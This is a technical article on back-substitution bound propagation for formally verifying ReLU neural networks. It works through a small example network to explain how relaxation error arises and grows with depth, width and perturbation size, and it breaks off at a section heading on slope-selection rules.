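# Error accumulation in back-substitution bounds for ReLU networks, and how the choice of relaxation reduces it

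## How back-substitution bounds a ReLU network

Back-substitution proves upper and lower bounds on a trained neural network's output over a given region of inputs. Programs that verify neural networks have relied on it since the late 2010s because it is fast and its bounds always hold. However, the bounds are often looser than necessary, and they tend to get looser as the network gets deeper.

The networks considered here alternate affine layers with rectified linear units (ReLUs). An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, using fixed weights, and adds a constant to each. A ReLU then replaces each resulting number x with max(0, x). The input x is called the ReLU's pre-activation. No ReLU follows the last affine layer.

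### The verification question

A verification problem is to determine whether a network maps every input in a given set to an output in a given acceptable set. The most studied case is robustness. Suppose a network correctly classifies a picture of a handwritten 7. It is robust on that picture if it still outputs 7 however the pixels are darkened or lightened, as long as each changes by at most ε. Testing examples cannot establish this because there are too many possible pictures. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) points out that a picture from the standard MNIST collection of digits has 784 pixels, so allowing just two values per pixel already gives 2^784 pictures.

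The network computes a score for each of the ten digits and answers with the highest, so "still 7" means that the score for 7 minus the score for any other digit stays above zero throughout the region. A positive lower bound on each of these nine differences proves this. Most properties of interest also reduce to the largest or smallest value of a single number that the network computes.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always produces a proof or a counterexample. Back-substitution by itself is sound but incomplete. If the property requires an output below 6.5 and the method computes an upper bound of 6.6, it returns "unknown", because the true maximum may lie on either side of 6.5.

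Verifiers settle for incompleteness because complete verification is computationally hard. Guy Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the search for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect none. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them. Their repair shows that the difficulty lies in choosing which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (giving zero). Once those states are fixed, every step of the network is linear, and checking whether a counterexample exists is a linear program (LP), which computers can solve in polynomial time. A list of on/off states is therefore a short certificate that is quick to check, and the problem is tractable for networks with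 a bounded number of ReLUs. With k ReLUs, there can be 2^k patterns to choose from.

For the other half of the proof, Sälzer and Lange encode 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses that each join three yes-or-no variables by "or". Small groups of ReLUs act as NOT and OR, and a final neuron counts the satisfied clauses. Since a network's inputs can be any real numbers, the proof must restrict each one to 0 or 1 (no or yes). It does this with an output condition that max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ equal zero, which is true only at x = 0 and x = 1. The corresponding expression in the 2017 proof also allowed other values.

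Restricting the shape of the network does not make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves a similar result for two-layer networks by encoding the question of whether a weighted graph has a cut of positive total weight. Most recently, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that deciding whether any input violates the property is NP-complete for deep networks with four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. Deciding whether every input satisfies the property is coNP-complete in the same setting. With one neuron per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, and widths two and three are open.

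These are worst cases, and a given network may be much easier. Even so, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that Reluplex, an exact solver from Katz's group, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with 300 neurons. Complete verifiers have since become much better, largely by using fast incomplete methods inside a branch-and-bound search, which splits the problem into cases such as "this ReLU is on" and "this ReLU is off" and bounds each case separately. The number of cases the search has to examine then depends on how tight these bounds are.

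### Interval arithmetic and what it loses

Interval arithmetic gives the sound bound that requires the least computation. It starts with a range for each input and propagates these ranges through the network one layer at a time. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper end of each range with a positive weight and the lower end of each range with a negative weight; for the lower limit, it does the reverse. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The method needs only one pass through the layers, so computation grows linearly with depth.

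*On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) contains a small network that makes all this easy to follow by hand. The network has three inputs, a, b and c, each in [−1, 1], and all its constants are zero.

- The first layer of pre-activations is a + b, a − b and c. Their ReLUs output r1, r2 and r3.
- The second layer is s1 = r1 + r2, s2 = −r1 + r2 + r3 and s3 = −r1 + r2 − r3.
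- The output is ReLU(s1) + ReLU(s2) + ReLU(s3).

Interval arithmetic gives the range [−2, 2] for a + b and a − b and [−1, 1] for c, and these ranges are exact. After the ReLUs, r1 and r2 lie in [0, 2] and r3 in [0, 1]. The next affine layer gives [0, 4] for s1, [−2, 3] for s2 and [−3, 2] for s3. (Zelazny and colleagues mistakenly print the last two as [−2, 4] and [−4, 2].) Adding the upper bounds after the final ReLUs shows that the output is at most 4 + 3 + 2 = 9.

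The true maximum is 6. The network reaches it at a = 1 and b = −1, where r1 is 0 and r2 is 2. Then s1 is 2, s2 is 2 + r3 and s3 is 2 − r3, so the sum is 6 for every c.

The extra 3 arises because interval bounds keep each neuron's range but discard every connection between neurons. The upper bound on s1 is 4 because r1 and r2 can each reach 2. But r1 = 2 requires a = b = 1, which makes a − b = 0 and r2 = 0, so no input makes both equal 2. The true maximum of s1 is 2. The total of 9 also requires the same neuron to take different values at once, with r1 equal to 2 in s1 but 0 in s2 and s3, and r3 equal to 1 in s2 but 0 in s3.

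### Two straight lines for each unstable ReLU

The remedy is to carry expressions through the network instead of numbers. If a bound on the output still contains r1 as a symbol, positive and negative occurrences of r1 can cancel. A linear expression in the values after an affine layer can be rewritten exactly as a linear expression in the values before it. ReLUs are harder to handle, and for them the method needs pre-activation bounds, which are numbers l and u such that the value x entering the ReLU provably stays between them for every input in the region.

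If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and outputs x. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and outputs 0. In both cases the ReLU is exactly linear over the region, and we call it stable. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable. The procedure loses precision only at unstable ReLUs, because their graph bends at zero and no single linear expression matches it over [l, u].

The smallest convex region that contains the bent graph is a triangle. Salman and colleagues credit this triangle relaxation to Rüdiger Ehlers, who used it in 2017. If y is the output of the ReLU, three inequalities describe it:

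y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The third is the line through the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). It gives the upper bound y ≤ ½x + 1 for r1 in the example, where l = −2 and u = 2, and y ≤ ½x + ½ for r3, where l = −1 and u = 1.

An LP solver can work with the full triangle. Back-substitution cannot, because the triangle has two lower edges. Singh and colleagues work out what would happen if the method kept both. A lower bound on a sum with p positive terms could use either edge for each term, which makes 2^p different bounds after a single layer, and the number would multiply again at every layer below. So the method keeps one upper line and one lower line per unstable ReLU. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is

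y ≥ αx, with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

α is the slope of the lower bound. A slope of 0 gives the flat edge, a slope of 1 gives the diagonal edge, and any slope in between gives a line through the corner at the origin.

The replacement is sound for any α from 0 to 1. For negative x, the ReLU outputs 0, αx is at most 0, and the upper line is at least 0 because x ≥ l. For positive x, the ReLU outputs x, αx is at most x, and the upper line is at least x because u(x − l) ≥ x(u − l) simplifies to x ≤ u. The choice of α affects only how tight the final bound is, and researchers have continued to study how to choose it. The example here uses α = 0 throughout.

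Dropping one lower edge makes the relaxation looser. With slope 1, the region between the two lines extends below zero, so it includes negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. With slope 0, it includes an output of 0 even when x is close to u.

### The algorithm, step by step

In 2018, Huan Zhang and colleagues published a procedure called CROWN. At about the same time, Singh and colleagues published essentially the same procedure as part of a system called DeepPoly. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, treat the names as interchangeable. They say that a later variant with adjustable slopes underlies the two best-performing tools in the past two editions of VNN-COMP, the competition for neural network verifiers.

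Given pre-activation bounds for all earlier ReLUs, back-substitution computes an upper bound on a neuron or on the output as follows.

1. Write the target as a linear expression in the outputs of the ReLU layer just before it. The affine layer supplies this expression exactly.
2. Look at the accumulated coefficient of each ReLU output, meaning the weight that now stands in front of it in the expression. Replace a stable ReLU by x or by 0. Replace an unstable one by its upper line if the coefficient is positive and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative.
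3. The expression now refers to the pre-activations of that layer. Substitute the affine layer that produced them, again exactly, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain.
5. Concretise: turn the expression into a number by setting every input with a positive coefficient to the top of its range and every input with a negative coefficient to the bottom.

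For a lower limit, swap the two lines in step 2 and the two ends in step 5.

The sign rule in step 2 keeps the result valid because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. An upper limit on −3y, for example, needs a lower limit on y. For an upper limit, an unstable ReLU with accumulated coefficient w > 0 contributes w·u/(u − l) to the coefficient of x and −w·u·l/(u − l) to the constant. With w < 0, it contributes w·α to the coefficient and nothing to the constant. Although the slope α appears only in lower lines, it therefore also affects upper limits through every neuron whose accumulated coefficient is negative.

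Step 5 is simple because the region is a box. If each input can move by up to ε from a starting point, the upper limit is the expression's value at that point plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) covers regions defined by other norms, where a different norm of the coefficients replaces that sum.

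Each replacement holds at every point of the region, so the final expression does too. The resulting bounds are therefore sound in exact arithmetic. Singh and colleagues designed DeepPoly to stay sound under floating-point arithmetic as well. LeCates and Wu say that their tool, like the other leading verifiers, uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic and guarantees its bounds only up to rounding error.

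### The example, worked through

Start with the second layer, since the final bound needs l and u for s1, s2 and s3. For the upper limit on s1 = r1 + r2, both coefficients are positive, so both ReLUs get their upper lines:

s1 ≤ ½(a + b) + 1 + ½(a − b) + 1 = a + 2 ≤ 3.

The input b cancels, which cannot happen with interval bounds, and the upper bound drops from 4 to 3. The lower lines are zero, so s1 ≥ 0.

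In s2 = −r1 + r2 + r3 the coefficient of r1 is negative. Its lower line with slope 0 contributes nothing, and the other two get their upper lines:

s2 ≤ ½(a − b) + 1 + ½c + ½ = ½(a − b + c) + 1.5 ≤ 3.

For the lower limit, we instead replace r1 with its upper line and the others with zero, which gives s2 ≥ −½(a + b) − 1 ≥ −2. The same steps place s3 in [−3, 2]. Both ranges are exact and match the interval bounds.

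Now the output. The range of s1 is [0, 3], so its ReLU is stable and passes s1 through. The other two are unstable. Their upper lines are (3/5)(s2 + 2) and (2/5)(s3 + 3), and therefore

output ≤ s1 + (3/5)(s2 + 2) + (2/5)(s3 + 3).

Substituting the affine layer and collecting terms gives 2·r2 + (1/5)·r3 + 12/5. The neuron r1 has vanished: it enters with weight 1 through s1 and with weights −3/5 and −2/5 through the other two, and these add up to zero. Intervals had let it be 2 and 0 at once. The coefficients that remain are positive, so r2 and r3 get their upper lines, and

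output ≤ a − b + c/10 + 4.5 ≤ 6.6.

| | Intervals | Back-substitution | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | [0, 4] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| s2 | [−2, 3] | [−2, 3] | [−2, 3] |
| s3 | [−3, 2] | [−3, 2] | [−3, 2] |
| Maximum output | 9 | 6.6 | 6 |

Back-substitution can now prove, for example, that the output stays below 7, which intervals could not. It still cannot prove that the output stays below 6.5, although this is also true, because the straight lines make the computed maximum 0.6 higher than the true one.

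Going further back can tighten a bound, even though every ReLU layer on the way adds a "≤" that can only loosen the expression. Zelazny and colleagues describe this as a trade in which the expression loosens but the method concretises it over ranges that describe the possible values better. In the example, concretising the output bound immediately, using the ranges of s1, s2 and s3, gives 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Going back one layer, to r2 and r3, gives 6.6, and continuing to the inputs leaves it at 6.6. For s1, however, continuing to the inputs lowers the bound from 4 to 3. Going back to the inputs can help because the input box is the exact region, whereas a box around a hidden layer generally contains many combinations of values that no input produces.

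The same reasoning explains why a verifier should bound a difference of scores directly. In Singh and colleagues' example, the two outputs have proved ranges of [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a lower limit of −1 for the difference, which doesn't establish which output is larger. When the analysis treats the difference as one more neuron and back-substitutes it, a term common to both outputs cancels and the lower limit becomes 1, which proves that the first output is larger. LeCates and Wu's tool, Luna, does this for every property by appending the property to the network as an extra affine layer.

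### Why the cost is quadratic in depth

The upper line of an unstable ReLU depends on its pre-activation bounds l and u, so back-substitution from the output can begin only after every unstable ReLU it passes through has these bounds. Tighter bounds make some unstable ReLUs stable, so they no longer lose precision, and shrink the triangle for the rest.

Interval arithmetic could compute the hidden-layer bounds in one pass, and some tools offer this as a faster mode with looser bounds. The standard method instead runs separate back-substitution passes for each hidden layer except the first, where intervals are already exact. The second layer's neurons go back through one ReLU layer, the third layer's through two, and so on, using the bounds from earlier passes. For L layers, the number of layer steps is about 1 + 2 + … + (L − 1), or roughly L²/2, which is why Roth describes the computation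 as quadratic in depth, compared with linear for intervals. Computation grows even faster with width. Singh and colleagues give the work for one neuron as on the order of n²L, where n is the size of the largest layer. With up to nL neurons to bound, the total is on the order of n³L².

In the worked network, the separate passes do not change the output bound. They tighten only the range of s1, whose ReLU was already stable, and intervals had already found the exact ranges of s2 and s3. All of the gain from 9 to 6.6 therefore comes from the final pass. The separate passes matter more in deeper networks, where interval ranges usually widen from layer to layer and soon make nearly every ReLU appear unstable.

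To save work, Luna first computes interval bounds for the whole network, then runs back-substitution only for neurons that still appear unstable, since the replacement for a stable ReLU is exact however loose its bounds are. Singh and colleagues note that an implementation can also stop a substitution at an intermediate layer and concretise there, or carry out full substitution for only some neurons. Both of these shortcuts save time but make the bounds somewhat looser.

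In 2025, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues introduced a way to shorten the running time without loosening the bounds in *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. Partway through a pass, their method combines the unfinished expressions with faster-to-compute linear bounds from a forward sweep, and drops any neuron that this already proves stable. On ResNet18 and ResNet34, image classifiers with 11.7 and 21.8 million parameters, it reduced running time by up to about 40% when perturbations were small. It saved little time on small models, and under large perturbations, where few neurons are stable, the extra checks sometimes made the run slower.

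## How the error arises and grows from layer to layer

In the worked network, back-substitution gave an upper bound of 6.6 on an output that never exceeds 6. The extra 0.6 comes from a single ReLU. The method used to trace this error works for any network, choice of slopes and input, and it shows what must be small for a bound to be tight.

### An exact account of the error

Rewriting an expression through an affine layer leaves its value unchanged, so error can enter only where a line replaces an unstable ReLU. Let w be the accumulated coefficient of that ReLU when the substitution reaches it, and let z be the ReLU's input value at a particular network input. For an upper bound, the upper line replaces the ReLU if w is positive. If w is negative, the lower line replaces it, and the negative coefficient turns the drop from the ReLU to the line into a rise. In both cases, the expression rises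 by |w| times the relaxation gap, which is the distance at z between the ReLU and the line that replaces it. For a lower bound, the signs are reversed.

Now hold one input x fixed and follow the expression back through the layers. Before any replacement, it equals the network's output at x. After the last one, it equals the final linear bound at x. The difference is the sum of all the rises on the way:

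bound(x) − network(x) = Σ |wⱼ| · gapⱼ(zⱼ),

where j runs over the unstable ReLUs of every layer and zⱼ is the value that enters ReLU j when the network runs on x. This is an equation, not an estimate.

Zelazny and colleagues group the same sum by layer, with one error term for each ReLU layer. *BernBRS* (2026), which verifies networks built from Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLUs, contains a similar identity for parallel upper and lower lines. The gap between each neuron's two lines is then constant, and the distance between the final upper and lower bounds is the sum of these gaps, each multiplied by the magnitude of that neuron's accumulated coefficient.

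In the worked network, the final linear bound was a − b + c/10 + 4.5. The table lists each ReLU's contribution to the bound's error at the corner a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, where the bound reaches 6.6, and at the centre of the box, a = b = c = 0.

| ReLU | Accumulated coefficient | Error at (1, −1, 1) | Error at (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| of s1 (stable) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| of s2 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| of s3 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
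| r1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| r3 | 1/5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 4.5 |

At the corner, s3 is 1, so its ReLU outputs 1, but the upper line (2/5)(s3 + 3) gives 1.6. Every other unstable ReLU with a nonzero coefficient is at an end of its range, where its upper line is exact, so the whole 0.6 error comes from the second hidden layer.

The error is much larger at the centre, where the bound is 4.5 and the network outputs 0. This error doesn't affect the result, because the method reports only the largest value of the linear bound, which occurs elsewhere. More generally, suppose the linear bound is largest at x*. The network's true maximum is at least its output at x*, so the reported number is too high by at most the error at x*. It is also too high by at least the error at any input where the network reaches its true maximum. In the example, the network reaches its true maximum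 of 6 at x*, so the reported number is too high by exactly 0.6.

The sum includes error only at inputs the network can receive. If the method concretises at a hidden layer, the box around that layer adds further loss. In the example, concretising at s1, s2 and s3 gave 8 instead of 6.6, and the extra 1.4 comes entirely from the box.

### How large a single gap can be

For the upper line, the gap is zero at l and at u and largest at z = 0, where it equals

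−ul/(u − l).

If u and −l are equal, the largest gap is u/2. In general it is smaller than both u and −l, so a ReLU whose range barely crosses zero can add only a little error. If both ends of the range are multiplied by the same factor, so is the largest gap.

Unlike the upper line, the lower line αz is exact at z = 0, and its gap grows towards the ends of the range, reaching (1 − α)u at z = u and −αl at z = l. The line is exact for every negative z if α = 0 and for every positive z if α = 1.

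Gaps grow faster than the perturbation at first. Suppose a pre-activation is 1 at the unperturbed input and can move by up to r in either direction. Up to r = 1, the ReLU is stable and adds no error. For larger r, the largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU is (r² − 1)/(2r), which is 0.75 at r = 2 and 1.875 at r = 4. Doubling r from 2 to 4 multiplies the gap by 2.5. The gap becomes roughly proportional to the perturbation only when r is large.

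### How later layers multiply a gap

The accumulated coefficient of a ReLU is a sum over all paths from that ReLU to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights and line slopes along it. In the example, r2 reaches the output through s1, s2 and s3, with slopes 1, 3/5 and 2/5, so its coefficient is 2 and any gap at r2 adds twice its size to the error in the output bound. The contributions of r1 cancel, so a gap there adds nothing. The slopes never exceed 1, so only the affine weights and the number of paths can make a coefficient large.

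Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, analyzes a network in which the size of the weights determines whether the error grows or vanishes with depth. Every layer has d neurons, the biases are zero, and all weights have the same positive value. Negative values can enter only the first ReLU layer, because everything after it is a sum of non-negative numbers. All later ReLUs are therefore stable and add no error, but each later affine layer multiplies the error from the first ReLU layer by d times the weight. With 100 neurons per layer, the error grows tenfold per layer if the weights are 0.1 and shrinks tenfold if they are 0.001. Tang calls the change from growth to shrinkage, which occurs where d times the weight equals 1, a phase transition.

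In this case, the network's outputs grow or shrink by the same factor as the error, so a bound that is off by 10% after the second layer is still off by 10% after the tenth. Deep networks are hard to verify when the error grows relative to the outputs. This can happen when later layers subtract large quantities from each other, because the outputs partly cancel while the non-negative terms in the error sum do not. It can also happen when later ReLUs are unstable and add more error.

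### Loose ranges make later gaps wider

The ranges [l, u] come from back-substitution through the earlier layers, so errors made there carry over into them. In the worked network, s1 = r1 + r2 has a computed range of [0, 3] and a true range of [0, 2]. This caused no further error because s1 was never negative. But if r1 + r2 − 1 is the input to another ReLU, its computed range is [−1, 2] and its true range is [−1, 1]. The wider range raises the largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line from 1/2 to 2/3.

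The looser range also raises the slope of the upper line from 1/2 to 2/3, so more of the error at r1 and r2 passes through. At a = 1, the new ReLU outputs 1. With the true range, its linear upper bound would be ½(a + 2), which is too high by 1/2 at that point. With the computed range, the bound is (2/3)(a + 2), which is too high by 1. The extra 1/2 is the sum of 1/3 from the wider gap at the new ReLU and 1/6 from the larger coefficients of r1 and r2.

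A loose range can also make a stable ReLU look unstable. If the constant is −2.5 instead of −1, the true range is [−2.5, −0.5] and the ReLU always outputs 0. But the computed range is [−2.5, 0.5], so the method uses an upper line with a gap of up to 0.42 for a neuron that should add no error.

Each such error widens the ranges in later layers, so the quality of pre-activation bounds is likely to matter more in deeper networks. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) reports an experiment consistent with this, in which a mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver was given naive, weak or strong pre-activation bounds. On shallow networks, the solver came within 1% of a proved optimum with all three. On a network with two layers of 800 neurons, the weak bounds gave better results than the strong ones and took far less time to compute. On the deepest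 networks, the strong bounds gave the best results. The experiment may understate how much the ranges matter for back-substitution, because a MIP solver splits into cases and can recover from a loose range, which back-substitution by itself cannot do.

### Detached bounds

Each upper line touches its own ReLU at both ends of the range, but a sum of such lines often does not touch the sum of the ReLUs.

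Zelazny and colleagues show this on s1, which is ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b). Adding the two upper lines gives the bound a + 2, but a + 1 is also a valid upper bound over the whole square of possible values for a and b. The line for the first ReLU touches it only where a + b is 2 or −2, at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The line for the second touches only at the other two corners. At each corner where one line is exact, the other ReLU receives 0, which is where its gap is largest. The total error is 1 along the entire edge of the square and rises to 2 at the centre, so the bound can move down by 1 and stay valid.

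A linear upper bound has optimal bias if lowering its constant by any amount would make it invalid. This happens exactly when the error is zero at some input in the region. If the error is positive everywhere, the bound is detached. Here a + 2 is detached and a + 1 has optimal bias.

The bound is detached if no single input makes every term in the error identity zero. Going back through another ReLU layer can only add non-negative terms, so the smallest total error cannot fall. This is why Zelazny and colleagues say that bounds become more detached with each iteration, though they do not measure how fast this happens.

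The output bound of the worked network is detached too. The upper line for s2 is exact at −2 and 3, and the one for s3 is exact at −3 and 2, but s2 − s3 always equals 2·r3. When s2 is 3, r3 is 1 and s3 is 1. When s3 is 2, r3 is 0 and s2 is 2. Neither upper endpoint therefore makes both lines exact. The smallest gap between the bound a − b + c/10 + 4.5 and the network's output is 0.4, at a = 1, b = −1, c = −1. Moving the bound down by 0.4 would still leave it 0.2 too loose, because it rises with c while the network's output at a = 1 and b = −1 is 6 for every c. Later methods measure the detachment and subtract it from the bound.

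### Detachment comes from ignoring correlations

None of this could happen if the pre-activations of a layer varied independently, each over its own range. In any weighted sum of ReLUs, a ReLU with a positive weight adds no error when its pre-activation is u, where the upper line is exact. A ReLU with a negative weight adds no error at 0, where the lower line is exact whatever its slope. If the pre-activations are independent, some input produces all these values together. The total error at that input is zero, so the bound has optimal bias.

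Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, point out that over such a box, a suitable choice of slopes makes the extreme value of the linear bound equal to that of the weighted sum itself. For an upper bound, slope 0 does this, because each positively weighted ReLU contributes its weight times u to both maxima and each negatively weighted one contributes nothing to either. Salman and colleagues prove that, over a box, the triangles of the separate ReLUs together describe the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the whole layer.

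The error arises because the ReLUs are bounded over a box that includes pre-activation pairs no input can produce. In the example, a + b and a − b each range over [−2, 2], but the pairs that occur form a diamond with half the area of the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. The bound a + 2, written in terms of these two pre-activations, equals the sum of the ReLUs at all four corners of the square, which lie outside the diamond. Chiu and colleagues call the loss from such an oversized region geometric, and the loss from the linear functions used as bounds over it functional.

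Back-substitution keeps some correlations when it combines and concretises the lines, which is why b cancels in the bound on s1. But it constructs the two upper lines beforehand from the individual ranges, without accounting for correlations, so these lines must also hold at the excluded corners.

Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness in methods that relax each ReLU separately:

- They relax a layer over a box of pre-activations, which discards correlations between neurons in the same layer.
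- They compute the pre-activation bounds recursively, so a loose bound in an early layer loosens all later ones. Salman and colleagues expect this to be a particular problem for very deep networks and for recurrent ones, which apply the same layers repeatedly.
- They lose some precision at every unstable ReLU.

Of these three, only the gaps at unstable ReLUs appear in the identity, so the three do not add up to the total error. Recursion widens those gaps unnecessarily, and ignored correlations prevent them from all being zero at the same input. In the worked network, recursion contributes nothing to the final 0.6, because the computed ranges of s2 and s3 are exact. Another source of looseness, not on the list, is that back-substitution keeps only one of the triangle's two lower edges.

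### Worst-case bounds on the error

Using the identity directly requires knowing the values inside the network at the input that matters. A simpler alternative is to replace each gap with the largest value it can take. Tang does this for parallel lines, where the lower line has the same slope, u/(u − l), as the upper one. The final bound is then off by at most the sum, over all unstable ReLUs, of the absolute value of the accumulated coefficient times −ul/(u − l).

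This can be very pessimistic. For the upper lines in the worked network, the same calculation gives 4.5, whereas the true looseness is 0.6. The largest gaps all occur at the centre of the input box, but the linear bound is largest at a corner.

Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, derive a sharper result for networks with one hidden layer. They consider the maximum of Σ cᵢ · ReLU(zᵢ) and bound it with a linear program (LP) that keeps all three edges of each triangle. If the LP and the true problem reach their maxima at the same input, the LP overestimates the maximum by at most

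Σ max(0, cᵢ) · (−uᵢlᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

Neurons with negative weights cannot push the LP's maximum up. The LP has both lower edges of each ReLU, so at a shared input it can never place these neurons' outputs below the true ones. Back-substitution has only one lower line per ReLU, so it can lose precision on these neurons too.

If the two maxima lie at different inputs, the formula must account for the distance δ between them. (Anderson and colleagues call this distance ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation size.) Moving the input by δ can change zᵢ by at most δ‖wᵢ‖, where wᵢ contains the neuron's incoming weights and the norm is the dual of the one that measures δ. Let mᵢ be the smaller of δ‖wᵢ‖ and uᵢ. A neuron with a positive weight cᵢ then contributes at most cᵢuᵢ(mᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ), and one with a negative cᵢ contributes at most |cᵢ|mᵢ. When δ is large, the total reaches its maximum of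 Σ |cᵢ|uᵢ.

For s1 = r1 + r2, the simple formula bounds the error at 1 per ReLU, or 2 in total. The actual error is 1, because the computed maximum is 3 and the true maximum is 2. The formula adds the largest gap of each ReLU, but both gaps are largest only when a + b and a − b are both zero. The computed and true maxima both occur at a = 1, where the two pre-activations sum to 2, so they cannot both be zero.

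Anderson and colleagues assume a shared maximum for the rest of their analysis, reasoning that an input which is worst for the network is probably worst for the relaxed network too. This is plausible but not a theorem. They then use the simple formula to choose where to cut the input region in two. Cutting it where zᵢ = 0 makes neuron i stable on both sides and removes its term, so they cut at the neuron with the largest term. They also prove that finding which cuts through first-layer neurons most reduce the actual error is NP-hard, which is a good reason to settle for a worst-case formula.

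### Growth with depth and width

The clearest results on growth concern interval arithmetic. The first affine layer of the worked network turns a and b into a + b and a − b. Applying it twice without a ReLU in between gives 2a and 2b, which lie in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4] because, after the first step, it ignores that a + b and a − b depend on the same inputs. After ten such layers, the true range is [−32, 32] and the interval range is [−1024, 1024]. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) calls this the wrapping effect, a term from the study of dynamical systems, and shows that it makes interval bounds grow exponentially even when each layer only rotates or reflects its input.

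The error also grows with the width of the network. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) analyses linear networks with random Gaussian weights, as they are before training, and compares the average width of the interval range with that of the exact output range. For two layers with 500 neurons between them, the interval range is about 18 times as wide as the exact range. This factor is proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons double it. With more layers, the factor is at least the two-layer factor raised to half the number of layers. For six layers of 500 neurons each, it is more than 5,000.

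These networks have no ReLUs, so back-substitution would compute their output ranges exactly, and the numbers measure the loss it avoids. They still matter for verifiers that take hidden-layer ranges from intervals to save time, because those ranges determine the lines that bound each ReLU. Interval bounds also grow in networks with ReLUs. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) finds that they explode in a simple untrained convolutional network, and that common ways of setting the initial weights widen them greatly from one layer to the next, especially in wide layers.

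There is no equally simple rule for back-substitution through ReLU layers. Tang reports having no such result for arbitrary or random networks with several layers, but proves that going back further can sometimes loosen the bound. A single ReLU with a pre-activation z in [−1, 1] shows why. The parallel lower line is z/2, which falls to −1/2, although the ReLU never outputs less than 0. If the later layers have positive weights, they multiply this −1/2, and the lower bound on the output can be too low by any amount. Stopping just after the ReLU and using its range of [0, 1] gives the exact bound. A verifier can avoid this problem by computing both bounds and keeping the tighter one, as Tang's algorithm does.

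How many layers back-substitution must go back to get the most precise bounds varies greatly between networks. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a test on 32 networks in which DeepPoly, one of the two original back-substitution procedures, went back a varying number of layers before concretising. On some networks, going back at all did not improve precision. On others, precision kept improving until the substitution reached the input. How a network had been trained did not predict which of these would happen. Where precision stopped improving early, ending the substitution at that point cut the running time by a factor of up to 139.

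### Growth with the size of the perturbation

A larger perturbation widens every range, which enlarges the gaps at ReLUs that are already unstable and makes more of them unstable. Tang gives a formula for the first of these effects in a single layer with parallel lines. Suppose the unperturbed input is random, with each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let t be ε times the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights, divided by their Euclidean norm. The lower bound on that neuron's output is then too low, on average, by at least

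(Φ(t) − ½)(t − 1/t)

times the Euclidean norm, where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For a neuron with 784 equal weights, t is 28ε. The formula gives 0.29 at ε = 0.05, 1.2 at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 at ε = 0.2. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights has a much smaller t and suffers less. When t is below 1, the formula gives a negative number and says nothing.

The decline in what the method can prove is steeper for whole networks. Salman and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained normally on MNIST digits. They ran a strong attack that searches for harmful changes, a MIP solver with a one-hour time limit, and a fast method by Wong and Kolter that amounts to back-substitution with fixed slopes, each at three perturbation sizes. The table gives shares of all test images.

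| ε | Withstood the attack | Proved robust by MIP | Proved robust by back-substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 89.9% | 86.5% | 64.9% |
| 0.03 | 79.6% | 51.3% | 24.2% |
| 0.05 | 46.6% | 6.0% | 0.6% |

At ε = 0.02, back-substitution proves about three quarters as many images robust as the MIP solver does. At 0.03 it proves less than half as many, and at 0.05 about a tenth. The true share of robust images lies somewhere between the attack column and the MIP column, because the attack may miss harmful changes and the solver often ran out of time at the larger perturbations. From the first row to the last, the perturbation grew two and a half times, and the share of images that back-substitution proved robust fell from most to almost none. Chiu and colleagues observe a similar decline even in verifiers that add branch and bound to these relaxations, and attribute it to the rapidly growing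 number of unstable neurons and the increasingly loose relaxations.

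## Fixed rules for choosing each slope, 2017 to 2019

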